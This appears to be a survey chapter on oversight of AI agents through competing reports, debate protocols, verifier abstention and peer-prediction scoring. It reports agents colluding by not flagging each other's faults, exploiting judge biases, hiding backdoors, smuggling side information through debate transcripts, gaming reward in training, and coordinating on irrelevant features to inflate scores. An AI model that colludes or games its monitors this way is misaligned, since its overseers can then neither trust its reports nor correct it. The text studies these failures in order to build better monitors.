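So far the agents have cared about what the monitor decides. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), two agents each care only about being the one the judge believes. One is an expert who knows the state, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. The paper's main application is to a person comparing answers from two chatbots, only one of which has looked up the facts.

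Suppose two agents each report how a change will affect a program's speed, on a scale from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. The expert has run the benchmark and the quack is guessing. The monitor has its own rough measurement, which is off by at most 0.5. In the equilibrium that is best for the monitor, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole scale. If only one report is within 0.5 of the monitor's measurement, it is the expert's. If both are, they are equally likely to be true, so the monitor does equally well choosing either.

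The monitor should favour the more extreme report when settling these ties. A coin toss would reward the quack for safe, moderate answers, because a false report of 0 fits the monitor's measurement 50% of the time and a false report of 1 only 25%. To make the quack indifferent between the two, the monitor must choose a false report of 0 about 42% of the time when it fits, and a false report of 1 about 83% of the time when it fits. This rule also makes honesty the expert's best policy. The monitor then picks the expert 79% of the time, or 95% if its own measurement is off by at most 0.1.

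A longer exchange cannot improve on simultaneous reports. The quack can always pick an imaginary result at random and answer every question as an expert with that result would. Even if the monitor learned which result each speaker was defending, it could only use its own measurement to choose between them. Simultaneous reports already let it do that, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that committing to a different rule or procedure would not help it further.

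A monitor can do worse when one agent hears the other's report before giving its own. If the monitor's measurement is off by less than 0.25, it does worse in every equilibrium with an honest expert than it would if both agents reported simultaneously. An operator in this situation should collect both answers before showing either agent the other's.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Exactly one speaker is the expert, and both speakers know which one it is.
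- The quack knows nothing that the expert doesn't. It can have a less accurate version of the expert's information, but the proof fails if each speaker has an independent measurement.
- The judge has some information of its own that the speakers cannot see. Otherwise, it could do no better than guess.
- The judge must choose one speaker. If it could commit to a rule that sometimes rejected both, it could get them to reveal which one was the expert.

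If two code reviewers had each examined different files, the second assumption would fail, and questioning them further might be useful. We can also infer little from the result about an expert with a stake in the decision, such as the coding agent. The result does not rule out that longer debates can help. The next section examines them under different assumptions.

### Dividing attention between two camps

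Sometimes neither side can fake evidence, but both can withhold it. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, ask how much of the judge's attention each side should get in this case. Their judge averages the evidence it sees without correcting for what is missing. The language models in the MixTalk game came close to this when they barely penalized missing facts.

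Suppose a program takes 9 seconds in one run out of five and 4 seconds in the rest, so the true average is 5 seconds. Two agents each hold records of many runs. One benefits from a high estimate and shows the monitor only 9-second runs, while the other benefits from a low estimate and shows only 4-second runs. If the monitor weights their evidence equally, its estimate is 6.5 seconds.

The operator can avoid this by giving the two agents equal numbers of slots and assigning each run its own slot before anyone knows the results. An agent may leave a slot empty but cannot put another run in it. The first agent has fewer favourable runs, so it fills only a fifth of its slots, all with 9s, while the second fills four fifths of its slots with 4s. The monitor sees 20% 9s and 80% 4s, so it estimates 5.

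In general, one agent shows every result above the monitor's final estimate and the other shows every result below it. Cao and Sun prove that all equilibria lead to the same estimate. If both agents' records come from the same population, equal shares of attention give the right answer with enough data, however lopsided the population is. Otherwise, the first agent's share r must satisfy

r × (average excess in its records) = (1 − r) × (average shortfall in the other's).

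The excess is how far a result lies above the true value, counting results below it as zero, and the shortfall is the reverse. If the second agent's runs took 3 or 7 seconds equally often, the average excess would be 0.8 and the average shortfall 1, so the first agent should get about 56% of the attention. But the operator has to choose the share before it knows the true value, and when the agents' records differ, there may be no share that is right for every value.

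When results vary continuously, giving an agent more attention makes it more selective, because it gains from leaving out results that are now below the estimate. The estimate still moves in its favour. In the example with identical populations, giving the first agent two thirds of the attention raises the estimate from 5 to about 5.7.

The rule about empty slots is essential because it stops agents from transferring unused attention to their best results. If they could, each would show only its most extreme results, and the estimate would no longer depend on the true value. A monitor allows this transfer if it reads a fixed number of pages from each side, whatever the agents put on them.

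Even with slots, the monitor loses some precision because each side still hides part of its evidence. In the running-time example, the monitor would need 36% more runs to be as precise as with full disclosure. Slots are therefore most useful when the operator cannot log every run itself, for instance because other companies own the records and agree to show only part of them.

### Correlated training and collusion

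All of these methods need agents whose interests differ in the right way. Collina and colleagues show that their condition is likely to hold if each agent's payoff equals the judge's plus independent random errors that average to zero. For two actions and two states, their formula requires 254 agents for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. An ε of at most 0.1 guarantees the monitor at least 800 correct decisions out of 1,000, compared with 700 if it blocks everything.

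Agents trained on similar data, or built on the same base model, will probably make correlated errors. Averaging 100 agents removes 99% of the variance if their errors are independent, but just under half if any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and in that case further agents hardly help. Changing the prompt, as the experiments did, may produce less variety than using models from different developers, and even those models may make the same mistakes. An operator can check for a shared bias by having each agent advise the monitor alone on changes whose quality is already known. If every agent causes more wrong approvals than wrong refusals, adding another agent of the same kind is unlikely to help.

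Competition can also make agents behave worse when the judge is easy to impress. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. The training made them more successful, but they also misbehaved more. In the information-design models above, an agent can defeat a misleading rival by offering the judge more accurate information, but only if the judge recognises that it is more accurate.

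Finally, agents may cooperate when the operator expects them to compete. Suppose two agents take turns writing and reviewing batches of 1,000 changes, and each earns 1 point when the monitor approves its own change and 0.5 when it blocks the other's. If both review honestly, each earns 300 points as author and 350 as reviewer, for a total of 650. If neither reports faults, each earns 600 as author and 200 as reviewer, for a total of 800. Either could gain in the short run by reporting faults in the other's changes, but agents that expect to meet again may not do so, and copies of the same model might adopt this arrangement without explicitly agreeing to it. The operator can remove the joint gain by giving reviewers at least as many points for a block as authors get for an approval, or by never letting two agents review each other.

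## Running a debate before a judge with limited computing power

A monitor can have all the relevant information and still be unable to work out what follows from it. For example, it may have the full code of a change but lack the time to work out what that code does on every possible input. The models in the earlier sections leave this problem out because they assume that a judge instantly draws every conclusion its evidence supports. For such a judge, a longer exchange can be useless, as it was with the expert and the quack. A judge with limited computing time can gain much more from argument, because one debater can direct it to the exact step where the other went wrong.

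### Following one line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which of them wins.

Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a billion. So the debater must also state how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points out a half with a wrong count. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests it.

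Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the judge runs in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time. A judge that hears only one side can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. Most researchers believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

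The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent must know the right count for each half to say which half's count is wrong. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they acknowledge may or may not be true in a particular setting.

The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made up of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value is wrong. With a million gates, the name takes 20 bits. The judge reads the name, the claimed value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, 23 bits in all. They prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs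 to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But these debaters also have unlimited computing power, and the judge will decide the whole case wrongly if it misunderstands the few bits it reads.

### A debate that the honest side can afford

An honest coding agent or reviewer also has limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design a protocol in which the honest side does little more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

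The task is a procedure with many steps, some of which require a judgement, such as whether a test is adequate. People may disagree on the answer, and an AI judge may answer differently on different runs, so each step has a probability of a "yes". In the coding example, the agent claims that the full review procedure would approve its change at least two thirds of the time, and a reviewer agent disputes this.

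1. The agent goes through the procedure step by step. At each step it estimates the probability of a "yes", given the earlier answers.
2. Each side asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no higher than the agent's estimate, they record a "yes" for that step, and otherwise a "no".
3. At any step, the reviewer can abort the debate by alleging that the agent's estimate is wrong.
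4. If the reviewer aborts, the judge answers the disputed question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with the estimate. The agent wins if they are close, and the reviewer wins if they are not.
5. If the reviewer never aborts, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

Questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other is a form of cross-examination. It stops the debater from choosing its supposedly random numbers to suit the answer it wants. Only one number needs to be chosen honestly at random for the sum to be random.

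In the paper's example, the agent reviews research on caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in that study. If the reviewer objects, people judge only that study, and the agent wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

An honest agent with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the reviewer does. If the procedure would approve the change less than a third of the time, an honest reviewer limits the agent's chance of winning to 2/5. Running the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the honest side's chance of winning to 99%.

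The judge can only detect errors large enough to measure, so small errors at many steps could add up to a wrong verdict. The protocol therefore requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most δ at every step, the probability of approval shifts by less than Kδ. Suppose the procedure consists of 100 checks and approves a change that passes most of them. If the change has a 90% chance of passing each check, K is about 2. If the procedure instead requires all 100 passes, lowering each chance from 100% to 99% cuts the probability of approval from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 63. The judge's work grows with the square of K, so the second procedure takes about 1,000 times as much work to judge.

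The number of answers the judge must give does not depend on how long the procedure is, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and a K of 2, the judge would have to answer the disputed question about 80 million times. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and about 400 answers would be enough if the judge only had to notice an error of 0.1. More answers from the same AI judge also wouldn't correct a bias that all its answers share, because the protocol treats those answers as the truth.

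### Flaws that nobody can find

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the agent has to write out its whole argument. For a code change, it would have to document answers to every possible objection in advance. A debate like the one about primes avoids this by examining only the disputed part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer who claims first that a function returns a wrong value, then that one library call doesn't behave as the agent says, and finally that the production system has a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version.

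But a dishonest debater can divide its argument so that nobody can find the mistake. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know that x isn't prime, because a fast test shows this without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor x to say which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The opponent can only guess, and the dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, the opponent will have found the mistake in about one debate in a million.

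Arguments of this kind are called obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes wrote about them in 2020 after seeing them arise in debates between people. They could easily arise with code, for example if an agent writes one huge function to do a complicated task. The function probably has bugs, but even the agent may not know where they are. The judge cannot simply side with a reviewer who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because an honest agent with a long argument would then lose too.

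### Asking for estimates instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover–estimator debate, in which the agent is the prover and the reviewer is the estimator. The estimator only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the mistake.

1. The agent makes a claim, and the reviewer estimates the probability that it is true.
2. The agent says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
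3. The reviewer gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. Software draws a set of answers from these probabilities, works out what they imply for the original claim, and compares the result with the reviewer's first estimate. The agent gains if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one.
4. The agent picks one subclaim, and both sides repeat the process with it. The stakes rise each time.
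5. At the end, the judge decides the last subclaim, and software scores the reviewer's estimate against that decision.

Suppose a dishonest agent makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The reviewer gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. It can still give the main claim a low probability, because it is sure that one of the ten is false. If the agent picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low and lets the judge decide, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, so its average gain is zero.

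More generally, the paper proves that some reviewer with only moderately more computing power than the agent can give estimates that the agent cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. An agent that lies then earns almost nothing. The extra computing power needed grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round. One factor in the paper's formula is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the reviewer using the true answers, so training would have to find a good reviewer another way.

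An honest agent earns more than a lying one only if it knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its steps to be right, ρ is 10, because the steps could fail on different occasions. An error rate of 10% per step could then make the conclusion wrong every time.

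The amount of training needed grows with ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds, that power is about 1,000 for the argument about the drug and 100,000 for the argument with ten essential steps. In the second case, training is no better than searching through all 100,000 parts at random.

An honest agent that has only an unstable argument loses the debate. The protocol rejects some true claims because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. In the original version of the paper, a faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this error.

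### What the protocols leave unsolved

No one knows how many questions have stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof that enough independent pieces of evidence will always produce a stable argument. But Brown-Cohen and Irving do not know how often such evidence exists, or whether a judge could tell that it was independent. A coding agent could probably make a stable argument that a function usually returns the right value, by testing it in many different ways. It would be harder to make one for the claim that each of 1,000 functions has a permission check, since a single exception would make the claim false.

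In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples that led her to describe the problem. She wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but prover–estimator debate can reject both. She suggested looking for a protocol that accepts a long argument if the debaters would quickly find any faulty part.

Another commenter asked what happens if the agent knows where the flaw is and the reviewer does not. Irving replied that the protocol needs the reviewer to know what the agent knows, as it would if both were copies of the same model. A stronger or very different agent could make arguments the reviewer cannot answer. Competition between agents had the same limitation when only one of them knew about a backdoor.

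An agent can also exploit bias in the judge. If the judge always considers positive-sounding claims likely, the agent can choose its subclaims accordingly, and Irving agreed that systematic bias can make the scheme unsafe. AI judges have shown such biases, for instance by rating identical work differently because of a note from a supposed expert. The theorems concern average payoffs, so they do not guarantee that the judge is right in any particular debate.

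Even a protocol without these problems would be only part of a case for trusting an agent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list four claims that an AI company would have to support:

- The agent has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate makes it mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
- The work it does can tolerate some errors.

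The theorems bear mainly on the second claim.

### What else a debate tells the judge

A debater usually has several honest ways to win, and it can choose between them for its own reasons. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe and picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge, but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody asked it to assess. Similarly, a coding agent defending one sound change could choose evidence that also improves the monitor's opinion of its other work.

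Holland and colleagues prove that, in the protocol with estimates and aborts, a debater can convey information about a separate matter while winning about as often as an honest debater would. The debater may reveal only a tiny amount in any one round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until little is left to reveal. The guarantee of a correct verdict therefore doesn't limit what else the judge, or anyone who later reads the transcript, can learn from it.

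The reviewer can already challenge a single estimate for being too far off. A proposed consistency check over several rounds would also let it challenge an agent whose recent estimates have been too high or too low on average. A check over 100 rounds can detect a deviation one tenth as large as a one-round check can. An honest agent with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, while an agent that deviates by more than the detectable amount wins at most 1/150 of the time.

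The judge has to do more work, because it checks the estimates from all the rounds in question. Smaller deviations still go undetected, and the guarantee covers only the strategy that Holland and colleagues analysed, so a transcript may still contain unwanted information. They also suggest restricting who can read transcripts or shortening debates, but note that each change could affect how often the verdict is right. An operator could at least pass on only the verdict to a judge that makes later decisions about the same agent.

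### When debate has helped weak judges

None of these theorems shows that a language model will judge a debate well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether one would, using programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. The baseline, called consultancy, had no critic. In both cases the judge could see the whole problem and solution, so it was limited by its ability rather than by missing information.

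They measured performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also checked how often the judge, when it was right, had verified the arguments for itself. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives these figures:

| Strong model and judge | Problems | Gain from debate, in percentage points | Judge verified, without critic | Judge verified, with critic |
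|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection.

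In one of the successful debates, the program had to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. It rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples it had been given and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program. In one of the failures, the critic correctly reported that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0, but the judge wrote out a table of checks that relied on a special case the program didn't contain, and accepted the program with high confidence.

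Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions they rejected barely changed. If the same reduction applied to the 700 unsound changes in the coding example, the monitor would wrongly approve about 50 to 70 fewer of them.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later replies, the judges' scores hardly changed, and in the pairs where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. An operator could save money by asking for a single critique. Later rounds might still be useful in training, which the study did not test. The protocols backed by theorems also need many rounds to narrow down a large dispute.

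Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, and the results depended on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They recommend testing the critic and the judge separately on a small set of problems with known answers, then reading some short debates to see whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Their judges are older models, but the more capable ones did verify claims, so newer models may do better.

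Debate has been less helpful to AI judges on questions of fact. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known science and technology. They selected judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing between two statements. Listening to a single advocate did not help.

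The results for AI judges were mixed. In the version without artificial starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. These results may differ from Elasky and colleagues' because a judge can trace a program through a counterexample but can't verify a historical claim just by thinking about it. The debaters here also had to defend their assigned statement even if it was false, whereas Elasky's critic was free to agree.

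Combining people's votes with weights raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant gain. In panels of similar AI judges, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

The debaters in these two studies had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite two other studies, from 2026, that used debate in training. In one, debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker judge. In the other, debate led to less reward gaming than a standard method of training with AI feedback.

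### One agent and a judge that can abstain

A judge can also question a single agent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth. They show that one system, the prover, can be enough if the result of a computation stays the same when a small share of the judgements in it are wrong. To change the result, the prover would have to falsify more than that share, and random checks would probably catch it. If it had to falsify 5% of the judgements, for example, 60 random checks would find at least one false judgement 95% of the time. (The judge also has to confirm that the prover answered the right questions, which takes up most of the paper.)

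Random checks are much less useful when a single fault is enough to change the correct verdict. If a code change is unsound because one of its 1,000 functions contains a backdoor, checking one function at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. A second agent that knew where the backdoor was could point to it.

The judge may make mistakes too, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how this limits the number of checks. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but adds another chance of rejecting a true one. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, whatever the prover says, and a true claim passes 98% of the time. After five checks, the judge accepts at most about 3% of false claims and about 90% of true ones. After ten, it accepts at most 0.1% of false claims but only 82% of true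 ones. If the operator wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, five is the only number of checks that works.

This calculation requires a limit on how often a false claim passes, and that limit must hold for every strategy the prover might use. A randomly chosen check can provide such a limit, but an AI judge's average accuracy can't, because the prover may look for the judge's weaknesses.

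In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried a similar method without such a guarantee. A prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest subclaim, and the prover can defend its answer or change it. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Otherwise it can abstain and leave the question to a person or a better model.

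On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier reported answers to 77% of the questions and got 84.2% of those right. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version reported only 43%, but got 97.6% of them right. From the published accuracy of the other answers, one can calculate what this means for 1,000 questions:

| Prover and verifier | Answers reported | Wrong answers reported | Correct answers withheld |
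|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 770 | about 120 | about 125 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 430 | about 10 | about 360 |

Both provers were right about 77% or 78% of the time overall, so the difference comes mainly from how the verifiers screened the answers. The GPT verifier would suit an operator who worries about wrong approvals, if someone can handle the 570 questions it leaves open. The Claude pair let through more than half of its prover's mistakes.

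On harder questions, a verifier's acceptance can also stop being evidence that an answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, the answers accepted by the verifier in some weaker pairs were correct no more often than those it rejected, and sometimes less often. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. The verifier still returns verdicts as usual, so an operator can discover the problem only by testing it on questions with known answers.

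## Scoring reports when the truth is never observed

An operator can test a verifier on questions with known answers, but sometimes no such questions are available. Suppose two AI reviewers each label the 1,000 code changes "sound" or "faulty", and nobody will ever find out which labels are right. The operator can still compare the two sets of labels. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that use such comparisons, rewarding a report for the information it gives about other reports on the same case.

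The simplest rule, one point per agreement, can reward carelessness. Suppose the coding agent has improved, and 900 of its 1,000 changes are now sound. Two reviewers that are each independently right 80% of the time agree on about 680 changes. If one of them stops reading and labels everything "sound", they agree on about 740. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this rule reliably encourages honest reports only if a reviewer always expects its peer to have reached the same conclusion. Here, a reviewer that finds a fault should expect the other to say "sound", because faults are rare and reviewers often err.

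### Why distorting a report does not pay

A better rule compares the labels with what chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each call half of the changes sound and agree on 80% of all changes. The figures in brackets show how often each combination of labels would occur if the reviewers' labels were unrelated.

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: sound | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.10 (0.25) |
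| First reviewer: faulty | 0.10 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.25) |

Total-variation mutual information is half the sum of the absolute differences, so the score is ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.3. If the first reviewer flips a random fifth of its labels, the two agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Each difference shrinks to 0.09, and the score falls to 0.18. A reviewer that guesses, or gives every change the same label, scores 0.

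The data-processing inequality, which earlier limited what a judge could learn from an agent's text, also covers this case. Let a be what the first reviewer found, r what it reports and b the second reviewer's report. If r depends only on a and on independent chance, then

I(r; b) ≤ I(a; b).

With two labels, this is easy to check. If the reviewer misreports "sound" as "faulty" with probability ε and "faulty" as "sound" with probability δ, its score is multiplied by |1 − ε − δ|, which is never more than 1. In the example, the factor is 0.6, which lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.18. The factor is also 1 if the reviewer reverses every label, so the operator needs a few changes of known quality to detect a reversal.

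### Asking whether two reports have the same source

Written reviews are too varied for a table of this kind. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, estimate the score with what they call a mutual evaluation game. Agents write reports on sources such as scientific papers, and an AI overseer reads the reports in pairs. It doesn't decide which report is better. It only decides whether the two reports are about the same source. The score is

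(share of same-source pairs it recognises) + (share of different-source pairs it recognises) − 1.

This never exceeds the true total-variation information. With the two labels above, an overseer could answer "same change" whenever the labels match. It would correctly classify 80% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, which again gives 0.3. The overseer's payment is the sum of the agents' scores, so it gains by classifying the pairs as accurately as it can.

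Robertson and Koyejo also prove a limit on how high a score anyone can certify from N pairs when an adversary may choose how the reports are distributed. If a lower bound on the score holds with confidence 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k it is at most 1 − 1/M for total variation and log M for Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure, where M = 2kN². The proof replaces the many rare reports with fewer, equally likely ones. A small sample almost never contains the same rare report twice, so it looks the same under both distributions.

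With 100 pairs and k = 20, the most anyone can certify is 0.9999975 for total variation, whose maximum is 1, and 18.6 bits for Shannon information. Two long reviews may share far more than 18.6 bits, and certifying each extra bit takes at least 41% more pairs. This is a good reason to prefer total variation. But the theorem only limits what can be certified, so it doesn't show that a score from 100 pairs is accurate or hard to manipulate. It also applies only to estimators based on which reports repeat, whereas the AI overseer reads the text.

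The experiments are more direct evidence. GPT-4o-mini produced translations, summaries and peer reviews for ten datasets, following about 30 instructions for each. Some instructions asked for faithful work or a different style, and others for distortion or minimal effort. The same model then served as the overseer and, for comparison, as an ordinary judge choosing the better of two answers. The information score separated good work from bad by more than half a standard deviation on all ten datasets. The ordinary judge did so on nine when it could see the source and on four when it could not. When it could not see the papers, it preferred the bad peer reviews to the good ones.

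Robertson and Koyejo then made superficial changes to one set of summaries, such as switching the case of every fifth letter. The information score still ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a mixed pair 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for the judge given the source. However, when Llama 3.3 70B was used for both roles on two of the datasets, the judge given the source separated good work from bad better than the information score did. An operator that can give a capable judge the source may gain little from the indirect method.

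Peer prediction looks more useful when the judge is much weaker than the models it judges. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a small model predict other participants' answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers. With a small model of only 135 million parameters, this recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than using a 7-billion-parameter judge in the ordinary way. But only one of the four copies that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover collusion.

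### How many cases a score needs

An operator has to estimate these scores from a limited number of cases, and a biased estimate may bring back the incentive to distort. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, explains that a fixed number of cases can give an estimate that is exactly right on average only if the score is a polynomial in the probabilities of the report pairs. Shannon information is not a polynomial, and neither is total variation, because of the absolute values. For two labels, an alternative is

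16 (P(both sound) × P(both faulty) − P(sound, faulty) × P(faulty, sound))².

This is the squared determinant of the table, scaled so that its maximum is 1. It is 0.36 for the two reviewers above and falls to 0.13 if one of them flips a fifth of its labels.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, prove that no useful score of this kind works with three cases or fewer. With two labels and four or five cases, the squared determinant is the only one, apart from rescaling. From six cases there are others. For four cases, the payment that varies least is:

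- 8/3 if the reviewers agree on all four changes, two sound and two faulty, or disagree on all four in an equally balanced way;
- −4/3 if each of the four combinations of labels occurs once;
- 0 otherwise.

The two reviewers above would get nothing for about 81% of such batches, so an operator should use larger batches if it can.

Kong extends the result to longer scales. If both reviewers choose among n labels, 2n cases are necessary and sufficient, so a five-point scale needs ten. If one reviewer has more labels than the other, every such payment gives that reviewer zero on average, whatever it reports. The determinant can also be zero when the reports are clearly related. Suppose the reviewers may also answer "unsure". If the distribution of the second reviewer's labels when the first says "unsure" is an average of the distributions when the first says "sound" and "faulty", the score is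 zero, however well the other two labels match. An operator that uses this score should give all reviewers the same short scale and leave out "unsure".

These guarantees also concern only the average payment. Zhang and colleagues warn that honesty may stop being the best strategy if the reward is not proportional to the score, as with a bonus for passing a cutoff. Suppose the operator keeps a reviewer only if its payment for four changes is positive. An honest reviewer in the example has a 15.4% chance of being kept. If it instead flips just enough labels to report two of each, its chance rises to 21.5% and its average payment stays the same. One remedy is a lottery for a fixed prize, where the chance of winning rises linearly with the score. This restores the incentive to be honest but makes the reward much noisier.

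### Shared mistakes and coordinated reports

Two reviewers that make the same mistakes can still score highly. Suppose 200 of the 700 faulty changes in the original batch have a subtle fault that both reviewers miss. They agree on every change, labeling 500 sound and 500 faulty, and get a total-variation score of 0.5, the maximum for two labels. If one reviewer learned to find the subtle faults and reported them, it would label only 300 changes sound and the score would fall to 0.3, so it would score higher by continuing to label those 200 faulty changes sound.

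This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the better reviewer has more information than its label conveys. If it could label obvious and subtle faults separately, an honest report would score 0.5 again, but finding the subtle faults would still earn nothing extra. The reviewer would also have more labels than its peer, so by Kong's result no payment based on a fixed number of cases could reward it.

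Reviewers can also coordinate on an irrelevant feature, such as length. If half of the changes are long and both reviewers label only the long ones "sound", they score 0.5, more than the 0.3 of the honest pair that agreed 80% of the time. If length is unrelated to quality, a reviewer that went back to honest labels while the other kept labeling by length would score 0. Copies of one model could learn such a rule in training.

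The reviewers may not even need to look at the changes. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) gives an example in which two reviewers always reach the same conclusion, which is equally likely to be "sound" or "faulty". Under an earlier version of the determinant payment, they earn 1/4 on average for four honest labels, but 1 if both always answer "sound, faulty, sound, faulty". Frongillo proves that honesty is still a best response if the other reviewers apply one rule to every case, even for a reviewer that sees the whole batch before answering. An operator can stop a fixed sequence of answers from working by giving each reviewer the changes in a different random order, but reviewers could still label changes by their length.

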